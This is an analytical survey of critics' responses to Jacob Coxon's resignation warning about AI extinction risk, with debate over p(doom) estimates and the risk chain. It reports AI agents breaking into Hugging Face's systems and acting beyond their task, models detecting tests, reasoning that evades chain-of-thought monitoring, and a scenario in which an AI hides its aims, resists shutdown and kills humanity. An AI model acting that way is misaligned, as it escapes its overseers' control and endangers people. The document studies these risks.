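# Skeptical and critical responses to Jacob Coxon's AI extinction warning

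## The resignation and the claims it made

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old artificial intelligence researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were racing to build machines far more capable than people, that neither was acting responsibly, and that those doing the work believed it could kill everyone. The posts spread much more widely than earlier resignation announcements of the same kind, and several of his colleagues replied publicly that he was right.

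Critics held quite different positions. Some researchers thought extinction was far too improbable to plan around, or that nobody could estimate the probability. Some technology leaders argued that the fear would do more damage than the technology. Security experts who considered current systems a serious danger wanted oversight based on incidents that had already happened, and writers on the left blamed the companies' pursuit of profit. Several of these critics accept part of what Coxon wrote, so it helps to distinguish his claims from what his colleagues added.

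### Coxon's work and what he gave up

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both are frontier labs, the industry's term for companies that train the most capable models. Pretraining is the first stage in building a language model, when it acquires most of its general knowledge by learning to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, and he did not work on safety.

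Coxon moved to Anthropic partly because it had a reputation for taking safety more seriously, according to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*. After some months there, he decided that no company could currently be trusted to build AI that outperforms people across a broad range of tasks.

Leaving cost Coxon money. He said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for four months, and that employees must stay for six before they can keep their shares. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Anthropic was then preparing a stock-market listing at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon told Axios that he had nothing left to gain from talking up that valuation, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. His stay at Anthropic may have been shorter than four months. In *I Agree With Jacob*,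 the technology blogger paddo (2026) says he joined in July, citing the Daily Caller, and mentions critics who put his stay at six weeks.

### The seven posts

Coxon announced the resignation in the first post and accused both companies: "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Superintelligence means an AI system more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. "Self-improving" refers to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same with less and less human input. People who worry about this expect progress to then speed up and become much harder to predict or control.

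Coxon then predicted that there would "soon be superhuman systems", able to hack anything, transform any field overnight and acquire real power and resources. He saw no sign of progress slowing. In the third post, which became the most famous, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" and that this could happen before the end of the decade. He denied that this was a marketing stunt. He said that executives and senior researchers choose measured words for the press but admit in private that they are afraid.

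Coxon gave different reasons why people at OpenAI and Anthropic kept building a technology they feared. At OpenAI, he wrote, many people had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said people at Anthropic had, but they expected everyone else to behave worse and so felt obliged to build it first. In his fifth post, he called this a "hubristic gamble" that should not be launched "from a private company's Slack", referring to the workplace chat software. He also objected to any attempt to "speedrun alignment", meaning to rush the work of making an AI system's behaviour and apparent goals match what people intend. He argued that rushing would make sense only for someone extraordinarily confident that no better course existed.

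The sixth post discussed remedies and was more hopeful than most retellings suggest. Over the summer, AI agents under test had broken into real computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, an AI company. (An AI agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out with software tools.) Coxon thought that such "warning shots" had made "pacing agreements between U.S. labs more viable". These agreements would limit how fast the companies make their models more capable. But he did not feel that the world was on track to prevent a global race, and he thought that preventing one might take "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

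Coxon closed by asking researchers still at the labs whether they wanted to start "a superintelligent RL run" when nobody rigorously understood the mind of the system being trained. (RL, or reinforcement learning, is a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.) He asked them to consider calling for different conditions before they carried on working because "it's happening anyway".

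The resignation post had more than 115 million views on X by 9 September, and 169 million views and 790,000 likes by the morning of 13 September, according to paddo. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, puts Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 at 6.1 million views and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 at roughly 1 million, although both men had given reasons similar to Coxon's. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before posting, and suspects that he also asked safety groups to share the posts. Lambert considers this normal practice, believes Coxon was sincere, and doubts that anyone involved expected this much attention.

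Coxon's later interviews softened some of the claims in his posts and strengthened others. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pressing on. He said that models that can tell when they are being tested had become a daily part of the work. He was more alarming in his comments to the Wall Street Journal. According to the summary in Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*, he said that events could slip beyond effective human control by the end of 2027. But TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) reported that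 he told Anderson Cooper people did not have to worry about AI wiping out the world yet. Gizmodo pointed out that he also acknowledged he was revealing no secret about what the industry's leaders believe.

### The replies from inside Anthropic

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within a day, and his reply did more than any other to enlarge the story. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* printed it beside Coxon's post. Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that people at the company really believed AI could kill all humans. He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but conceded that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one.

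The 10 percent estimate is Hubinger's. Coxon's posts contain no probability, although many later accounts conflate Coxon's warning with Hubinger's estimate. Hubinger's estimate covers the ten years to 2036, while Coxon referred to the end of the decade, which was then between three and four and a half years away, depending on whether the decade ends in 2029 or 2030.

Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, posted a longer reply in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly within the next few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. The quoted phrase makes his statement broader than Coxon's or Hubinger's because it includes catastrophes that leave people alive. He said the developers continue partly for commercial reasons and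 partly because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals who would abuse the technology or build it less safely.

Marks also described the technical problem behind the fear, which is that engineers cannot program an AI model's behaviour the way they program ordinary software. Their training methods nudge a model towards better behaviour but do not align it robustly. "Insofar as there is a plan", he wrote, it is to make models good enough at alignment training that each generation can align its successor better than people can align the current one. He added that many staff at the labs badly want to slow down, and cited an open letter on the subject that he and more than a thousand other lab employees had signed in July. In Lichtenberg's report, a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". When CBS asked Anthropic for a response, the company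 said it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded on 13 September. "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," he told CNN. In an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he called the speed of progress a warning sign and said, "We need to slow down." But Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei had written, in an essay on pacing published the day before, that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. paddo reads the two men as sharing a diagnosis but disagreeing about the remedy, particularly about whether a private company should set its own pace.

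Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

### Pachocki's essay

Several critics respond to Coxon's posts together with a long essay that OpenAI's chief scientist had published on the company's website two days earlier, on 6 September. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that internal results give him a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. If development stays on its present path, he expects the systems of the next few years to bring jumps in ability at least as large as the recent ones, and increasingly to drive their own development. He concludes that this "is a time that calls for extreme caution".

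His title comes from his view of what these systems are. He argues that engineers grow an AI model more than they design it, by repeating a simple optimisation step an immense number of times. The result is so complex that researchers can study small mechanisms inside it, as neuroscientists study a brain, without arriving at a description of the whole. Its intelligence does not resemble a person's, so nobody should assume that it has human principles by default. In his view, it could be dangerous without matching people at everything, if it surpassed them at enough things.

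Pachocki distinguishes two kinds of alignment. Goal alignment is whether a system tries to accomplish the goal at hand. Value alignment is whether it holds to broad principles when its instructions are unclear, the situation is unfamiliar, or someone is trying to mislead it. He considers value alignment more important in the long run. The difficulty there is generalisation, meaning whether behaviour learned in training carries over to situations that training never covered.

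Developers currently have two main ways of training for it, and he finds a weakness in each. They can reward a model for following written principles, which works well on average but depends on how many situations the training covered. He writes that in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents respected a limit on manipulating people but still took other actions outside their task. Developers can also steer a model towards the better-behaved parts of its training text. Enough later training on very hard objectives can undo that, because the model may learn to adjust its good-sounding reasoning to fit whatever achieves the goal.

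Developers have no satisfactory theory of generalisation, so they have to watch what models do. OpenAI's main method is to read the chain of thought, the working a model writes before it answers. The company avoids rewarding or punishing that text during training, so the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

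The strongest case he sees for continuing to train smarter models quickly is that people will need capable, aligned AI to secure computer systems and to defend against dangerous AI that others build. He warns against letting that argument "become an excuse for recklessness". OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he believes there is no other way to stay at the frontier, though he says this does not mean that speeding up is the right collective choice. He recommends that companies use increasingly automated research to improve alignment and monitoring, and slow down when confidence in safety falls behind. He also suggests that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce minimum safety standards as a condition of further development. He believes no lab has yet solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum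 speed "for much longer", and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. He describes the danger as people losing control of the future, and he neither uses the word "extinction" nor gives a probability of it.

### Five claims

Coxon's posts run several assertions together, and a critic can reject one while accepting the rest. They separate into five.

1. People building AI sincerely fear that it could cause human extinction. This is a claim about what insiders believe, and it could be true even if the belief is mistaken. Coxon attributes the fear to "the people building AI" without saying how many of them share it.

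2. Superhuman systems are near. Coxon's word is "soon", and he gives no date in the posts. He has in mind systems that can break into any computer, overturn whole fields of work and gather power for themselves.

3. These systems could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In the thread this is the content of the belief that Coxon reports, and the verb is "could". He adds in his own voice that "no other human activity poses this level of danger", which makes it fair to treat the claim as his too.

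4. The companies are acting irresponsibly. The charge covers both OpenAI and Anthropic and concerns their decision to run the race at all. As Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, observes, Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake. He thought it inadequate to the pressure on it.

5. The companies will not slow down without outside intervention. No single sentence in the thread puts it this way. The claim rests on his description of labs "locked in a race", his objection to private companies taking the decision alone, and his suggestion that a ban might become necessary. His wording is softer than the summary, because he also thought agreements between American labs had become more feasible and hoped that researchers inside them would press for change. His firmest doubt concerned the global race.

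## The dispute over the 10 percent estimate

Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade soon drew as much argument as the resignation. Some critics thought 10 percent was far too high, and others thought nobody could estimate the chance at all. These objections conflict, because a critic who believes nobody can estimate the chance has no basis for calling 10 percent too high.

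### What kind of number it is

Some probabilities come from counting. An airline that records three engine failures in a million flights can report a frequency of three per million, and anyone else who goes through the same records will arrive at the same figure. Hubinger's estimate is a subjective probability, which expresses how strongly a person expects something given everything that person knows. One way to find out someone's subjective probability is to offer a choice between two bets with the same prize. One bet pays if the event happens, and the other pays if a blindfolded person draws a red ball from a jar of 100 balls, 10 of them red. Someone who does not mind which bet they get considers the event 10 percent likely. (Extinction strains the device, since nobody would be left to collect.)

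Two people can study the same evidence and hold different subjective probabilities without either making an arithmetic mistake. The rules of probability require only that each person's estimates be consistent with one another. For example, no one can consistently rate extinction by 2036 as less likely than extinction by 2030. Comparing forecasts with outcomes can still reveal a bad forecaster, but only over many forecasts. A meteorologist is well calibrated if, for instance, it rains on about one in ten of the days given a 10 percent chance of rain. Human extinction can happen at most once, so no one can build a similar record of forecasting it.

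People in the industry call a personal estimate like this a p(doom), a half-joking name for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The figures are hard to compare because "doom" covers so many outcomes. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, usually gives 10 to 20 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes this as his estimate of the chance of human extinction. In an earlier interview quoted by Fortune, he gave the same range for the chance of AI systems taking control from people. According to Scribner's *Enough predictions* (2026), the podcast host Ezra Klein cited the figures to a guest as the chance of societal collapse. Dario Amodei's figure, which Axios gives as 25 percent, is for things going "really, really badly", which would include many disasters that people survive.

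Deadlines and conditions vary too. Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, but *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) moves the deadline to 2030, which makes the claim considerably stronger. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports it as the risk "without proper safeguards", a condition absent from Hubinger's post. A p(doom) also includes a guess about what people will do, so two researchers who consider the technology equally dangerous will give different figures if only one expects governments to stop it in time.

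### Estimates below and above 10 percent

Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, is the best-known researcher to dismiss the risk altogether. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Much of his reasoning concerned the summer's incidents. He said the agents that broke into Hugging Face were doing what their operators had asked, and got out because their sandboxes, the sealed-off environments for testing software, were "leaky and horribly designed". He considers such failures "totally preventable". He may well be right about July's break-in, but that would not refute Hubinger, because the 10 percent estimate is mostly about systems that nobody has built yet. According to Maxwell, Hubinger also considers the current risk low.

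Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, disputed the nearer deadline of 2030, which is the date in his title and falls six years before Hubinger's decade ends. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts much of what Coxon wrote. He considers Coxon a credible witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, agrees that the companies are guilty of hubris, and defends him against false stories about his career. But he sees little reason to think that people good at building models understand how the rest of the world works. Marcus presumes that superintelligent machines will arrive eventually. His main objection is that he has never seen anyone from the worried camp explain, with any sophistication, how such a machine with a motive to kill would bring about "the complete annihilation of the human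 species".

The psychologist Steven Pinker spent the autumn arguing with Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and helped write AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which an AI may exterminate humanity. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) reports that Alexander has put the probability of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, without giving dates. Pinker does not accept the view of intelligence behind such scenarios, in which a machine's power can grow without limit. He also objects to assigning numbers, and called Alexander's odds "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins, 2026, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*).

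Nathan Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, places Hubinger's figure well outside the mainstream. He does not offer a rival figure, but he counts "moderate probabilities of mass extinction" among the most extreme views of risk and observes that these were the views that reached the public.

Other researchers find 10 percent too low, or at least not alarming enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has warned about superintelligence for two decades. In its introduction to the subject, *The Problem* (2025), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues call human extinction "the expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like present methods. Someone could accept that conditional forecast and still put the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10 percent if they thought superintelligence would probably take longer.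 Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, gave no percentage but wrote in September that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) points out that Christiano had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and be made safe, so his statement shows that one of the field's more moderate figures has changed his mind.

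### Hinton's "wild guess"

Journalists quote Hinton more often than any other scientist on this question, and his estimates have varied considerably. When an interviewer asked him in March 2023 for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed and said it was "somewhere between, um, naught percent and 100 percent", adding only that it was "not inconceivable", according to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*. Bensinger and colleagues quote him as saying elsewhere that 10 percent in the next 20 years would be a reasonable number to give a government, and in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was "more than 50%".

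He told CNN in August 2026 that estimates like his are a "wild guess" because there is too little evidence to calculate a precise probability, Scribner reports. He had used the same phrase in the interview that Fortune quoted, where he was confident only that the chance of a takeover was very likely above 1 percent and very likely below 99 percent. He thought "pretty much all the experts" could agree on that range, though LeCun evidently does not.

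On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, Hinton discussed the 10 percent estimate on the BBC's Newsnight. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), reports that he considered 10 percent not unreasonable and 1 percent silly, but insisted that nobody knows how to work out the figure. He also said that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years and now thought it might come within ten. The site wrongly attributes the 10 percent estimate to Coxon. If nobody knows how to estimate the chance, it is not obvious why Hinton can rule out 1 percent. His position makes more sense if he means that people who understand so little about a technology should not be 99 percent sure of surviving it.

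### The argument that the number carries no information

Critics who object to any figure at all have an argument with three premises.

1. AI has never caused an extinction, so there is no reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases in which someone could count how often the event occurred.
2. Researchers share no model of how AI would cause extinction from which they could calculate a probability.
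3. People who forecast the course of AI have no record of success that would justify trusting their judgement without data or a model.

Critics conclude that "10 percent" carries no information about the world, although it sounds as if it does. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the engineer Gold (2026) writes that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a history of predicting one. Most people without a technical background, including journalists, will nevertheless assume that a figure from Anthropic's head of alignment science is an expert estimate. Shendruk similarly complains that the percentage lends a sense of authority to an otherwise wild claim.

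The first premise is true of AI, though forecasters can borrow a reference class from elsewhere. Their answer then depends almost entirely on which one they borrow. A typical mammal species lasts around a million years, which suggests an extinction risk of about one in 100,000 in any given decade. Someone else might look at what happened to other human species after *Homo sapiens* spread across the world; all of them are now extinct. The two sides disagree about whether a superintelligent machine would be to people what people were to the Neanderthals, so neither can settle the matter by pointing to a base rate.

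Sebastian Benthall, who writes the blog Digifesto, presses the lack of a model. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a standard formula for risk:

R = H × E × V

H is the probability of a hazard, E is the value of whatever is exposed to it, and V is how vulnerable the exposed thing is. For an earthquake, engineers can specify the strength of the shaking, the buildings in the area, and the share of them that would collapse. For AI, the exposure clearly includes everyone alive, but Benthall argues that "AI" is far too vague a name for a hazard. He also finds it grimly funny that Samuel Marks wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", and asks what those outcomes could be.

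A forecaster can answer part of this by breaking the event into steps, although the result then depends heavily on each guess. For example, someone might give a 50 percent chance that a company builds superintelligence within ten years, a 50 percent chance that people then lose control of it, and a 40 percent chance that everyone dies as a result. Multiplying the three gives 10 percent. A more sceptical person might choose 20 percent, 20 percent and 10 percent. None of those numbers is outlandish, but they give 0.4 percent, which is 25 times lower. Breaking up the estimate shows where two people disagree, but not who is right. Marcus objects to the last step, for which he thinks nobody has made a serious case.

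The record of past forecasts is poor on both sides. The philosopher Michael Huemer opens *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?* with a list of predictions that came true late or not at all. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39 years for a machine to beat the reigning champion in a match. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that in recent years the sceptics have been wrong. By his account, Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that language models would get much more capable. Part of the argument in 2022 was over whether larger models would learn to add two trophies and one trophy, and this year an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Still, being right about how fast AI improves doesn't make someone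 right about whether it will kill anyone, so this exchange is better evidence about when powerful systems will arrive than about what they will do.

The premises establish that the 10 percent figure is not a measurement and should not be trusted like an accident rate, but they do not quite establish that it carries no information. When the head of alignment science at Anthropic puts the risk above 10 percent, listeners learn that he considers it neither negligible nor close to certain, and that he works there anyway. Axios describes the figure as shorthand, inside a lab, for "enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology". The argument is also awkward for critics who think the risk is practically nil, because they have no reference class, agreed model or track record either.

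### The reply that every decision implies a number

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained to Klein that Hinton's figure was "not grounded on science". Hinton answered him in October in an interview with the Guardian. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) reports him as saying that he was not making a prediction, but wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening. He said that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10 percent chance of rolling over. The comparison makes his number seem a little firmer than it is, because an engineer could measure the car's risk by testing a hundred cars. But a passenger who had only a mechanic's guess would still have to decide whether to get in.

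That is the core of the case for stating a figure. Suppose that a government is considering a restriction on AI training that would cost C and would certainly prevent a loss of L, and that the loss would otherwise occur with probability p. On the usual way of weighing costs and benefits, the restriction is worth having if

p × L > C

A government that rejects the restriction is therefore acting as if p were smaller than C divided by L, even if no official writes down a value for p. Leaving p unstated makes that assumption harder to challenge, and it does not make the decision more scientific.

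Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, gives an example of why people bother. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician and Fields medallist, does not know how worried to be. He used to dismiss the risk with arguments that he now thinks have well-known answers, and he says he is far too uncertain to recommend a position. In October he explained why he had nevertheless agreed to advise a new institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety. If their work lowered the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, he noted, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. (He is multiplying a world population of a little over eight billion by one in a thousand.)

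His sum can be extended to show why the rough size of the estimate matters. If the risk is 10 percent, a project that removed one hundredth of it would save about eight million lives in expectation. At 1 percent, it would save about 800,000, which would still justify a very large budget. At one in a million, it would save around 80, and the money would do more good in an ordinary hospital. So a policymaker has little need to know whether 10 percent should be 7 or 15, but does need some idea of whether the risk is nearer to one in ten or one in a million, and someone who declines to give any number doesn't help with that.

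The critics are right to worry about this style of reasoning. When billions of lives are at stake, even a tiny, made-up probability can justify almost any expense. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction already comes to more than 8,000 expected deaths. The sensible precaution is to give a range instead of a single figure and check whether the decision changes anywhere within it. Hinton's range of 1 to 99 percent is useful despite its width, because even 1 percent would justify many safety measures. This doesn't settle the dispute, however, because LeCun and Pinker would put the bottom of the range far below 1 percent, if they agreed to give a figure at all.

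### What surveys and tournaments have found

A large group's estimate might mean more than one person's. The best-known attempt to gather such estimates is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 and reported in 2023. It brought together 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and 80 specialists in AI, biological weapons, nuclear war and other dangers. They spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. The organisers defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000.

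AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed researchers who publish at the field's main conferences. In its 2022 survey, the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". This is the result newspapers have repeated most often, and the Texas Orator's *Our Final Invention?* (2024) quotes it. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites a later round, from 2024, to show that the fear extends well beyond the AI companies. According to Alexander, that survey reached 1,580 researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, and over half of them gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something similarly permanent, so the median was at least 10 percent.

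| Source and year of forecasts | Respondents | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | AI specialists | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 AI researchers | Long-run effect of advanced AI is "extremely bad" | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Part of a sample of 2,778 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% |
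| AI Impacts, 2023 | Another part of the same sample | Human inability to control AI causes that outcome | 10% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | At least 10% |

None of these questions matches Hubinger's claim. The AI Impacts questions include futures in which people survive but permanently lose power over their lives, and the versions in the table set no deadline. The tournament asked about extinction alone, but over 78 years. Spread evenly over that time, the AI specialists' 3 percent comes to about 0.4 percent a decade, and the superforecasters' figure to about 0.05 percent. Hubinger's estimate for the next ten years is about 25 times the specialists' rate and 200 times the superforecasters' rate. All the tournament forecasts predate ChatGPT, and the participants might well answer differently today.

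The 2023 survey also gives reason to doubt that people hold these numbers firmly. Researchers asked about extinction or disempowerment through loss of control of AI gave a median twice as high as those asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI by any route, although the narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual need have contradicted themselves. But if mentioning loss of control is enough to double the typical answer, many respondents were probably inventing a figure on the spot. That supports Gold's and Shendruk's suspicion of the specific numbers. It is weaker evidence against the finding that AI researchers, as a group, do not regard the risk as negligible. The 2024 result is also hard to reconcile with Lambert's view that moderate probabilities are extreme, unless most respondents had disempowerment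 in mind.

### Why specialists and trained forecasters disagree

Months of argument in the tournament barely narrowed the gap between the superforecasters and the specialists. Part of the gap probably comes from who joins each group. People who already fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers, so a panel of specialists will contain more worried people than the evidence alone would produce. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolve within months or a few years, mostly about politics and economics. Expecting things to stay roughly as they are works well on such questions but may work badly for a technology without precedent.

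The Forecasting Research Institute examined the disagreement more closely in 2024 by recruiting 22 people for a joint project, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried participants, all specialists, gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. The two groups then looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Neither group moved much towards the other, and they expected one of the best questions to close only about 5 percent of the gap.

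The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery, and the worried group gave 40 percent. Much of the sceptics' disagreement with the specialists was over how soon the harm would come and whether it would amount to a catastrophe. Hubinger, with his ten-year window, is among those who warn of the earliest and most severe harm.

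The institute checked the tournament's shorter-term questions in 2025 and found that the superforecasters and the specialists had been about equally accurate. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 8.6 percent. An AI did so that July. Participants who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about extinction than those who did badly, so a good record at predicting three years of AI progress does not seem to show whose p(doom) to trust.

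### Whether survival would test the estimate

A short calculation shows that if the world reaches the end of 2030 unharmed, Hubinger's estimate will look almost exactly as plausible as it does now.

If the estimate is exactly 10 percent over ten years and the risk is the same every year, the chance of surviving all ten years is (1 − *h*)¹⁰ = 0.9, where *h* is the yearly risk. Solving for *h* gives about 1.05 percent a year. The chance of extinction in the first four years, roughly up to the end of 2030, is 1 − 0.9^0.4, or about 4 percent.

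Someone who believed this would have given humanity about a 96 percent chance of surviving the four years, while someone who believed the risk was zero would have been certain of survival. Survival therefore favours the zero-risk view by a factor of 1.04 (1 divided by 0.96). An onlooker who began by thinking the two views equally likely would then put 51 percent on zero risk. Surviving the full ten years would raise that only to about 53 percent. At the same yearly risk, people would have to survive for more than 280 years before the evidence favoured zero risk by 20 to 1.

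However, a constant risk poorly describes Hubinger's view. If he thinks the current risk is low and the ten-year risk is above 10 percent, he must place most of the danger in the later years, when he expects far more capable systems. The table compares three ways of reaching 10 percent over the decade.

| How the risk changes | Risk in year 1 | Risk over years 1 to 4 | Risk in year 10 | Factor favouring zero risk after four years |
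|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 1.05% | 4.1% | 1.05% | 1.04 |
| Rises by the same amount each year | 0.19% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.02 |
| Doubles each year | 0.01% | 0.15% | 5.1% | 1.002 |

If the risk doubles every year, four safe years provide almost no evidence that the fear was exaggerated, because a 9.9 percent risk still lies ahead in the remaining six. But someone who holds the estimate can use the same reasoning to explain away any number of safe years by moving the dangerous ones further off. Hinton, however, has moved his expected date closer, from several decades away to about ten years.

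Forecasts of an early catastrophe run a greater risk of being proved wrong. If someone gave a 50 percent probability of extinction by the end of 2030, humanity's survival into 2031 would halve the odds that their view was right. In one ending of AI 2027, a scenario Alexander helped write, the machines kill nearly everyone in mid-2030. Coxon's deadline is the end of the decade, but the word "could" commits him to no probability, so his warning would not be disproved if that date passed without extinction.

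## Objections to the idea that AI systems could cause extinction

Neither Coxon's posts nor Hubinger's estimate explains how an AI system would kill anyone. Both men rely on an account that philosophers and AI researchers developed over many years, most influentially Nick Bostrom in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Experts are divided over it. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* put that question to five experts, and three said no. Critics who go into technical detail usually dispute one step of the account, and a strong objection to one step may not apply to another.

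### The chain of events the warning assumes

The story has five links.

1. Companies build AI systems far more capable than people.
2. Training leaves one of these systems pursuing an outcome that its developers did not intend.
3. The system hides this, because developers who noticed would retrain it or switch it off.
4. It gains real power over computers, money, weapons, factories or the people who run them.
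5. People fail to stop it, and it kills them because they are in its way or might interfere.

Pinker opens his November essay with a concrete extinction scenario, the "race" ending of AI 2027. In it, an AI behaves so well that its developers think they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases and ends poverty. Then it covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, sees the remaining humans as an impediment, kills almost all of them with engineered diseases and sends drones after the survivors.

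The links are not independent, because a more capable system would probably also be better at hiding its aims, gaining power and resisting shutdown. If the first link holds, the later ones are therefore more likely too. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* also describes two dangers, and the chain covers only one of them. The other is that people deliberately use a powerful AI as a weapon. This doesn't require the AI to have an unintended goal, so objections to the second and third links don't apply to it.

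In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball thinks the real counter-argument concerns the framing, which the industry has chosen, rather than the probabilities. But anyone who claims that the extinction story is false, and not only that the wrong people are telling it, has to say which part of it is wrong.

### Whether uneven abilities rule out superintelligence

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, doubts the first step in the argument in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, published the day after Coxon resigned. He does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because the models' abilities are "more jagged and limited" than readers of OpenAI's press releases might suppose. AI researchers call a system "jagged" when it does one task very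 well and a similar one badly. Pinker makes a related point when he treats intelligence as a mechanism rather than an elixir. A mechanism does particular things, so Robbins's question, "Smarter at what?", is a reasonable one to ask about any supposedly superhuman machine.

An older version of the objection was that AI progress was running out. In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* mentioned evidence that improvements had recently slowed. Results in 2026 contradicted this objection. In the spring, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, in which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946 that the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a plane grows only slightly faster than *n*. The model showed that it grows faster than he thought. The solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which Alexander cited to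 Pinker in October, was much more famous, and AI systems proved other long-open results during the autumn.

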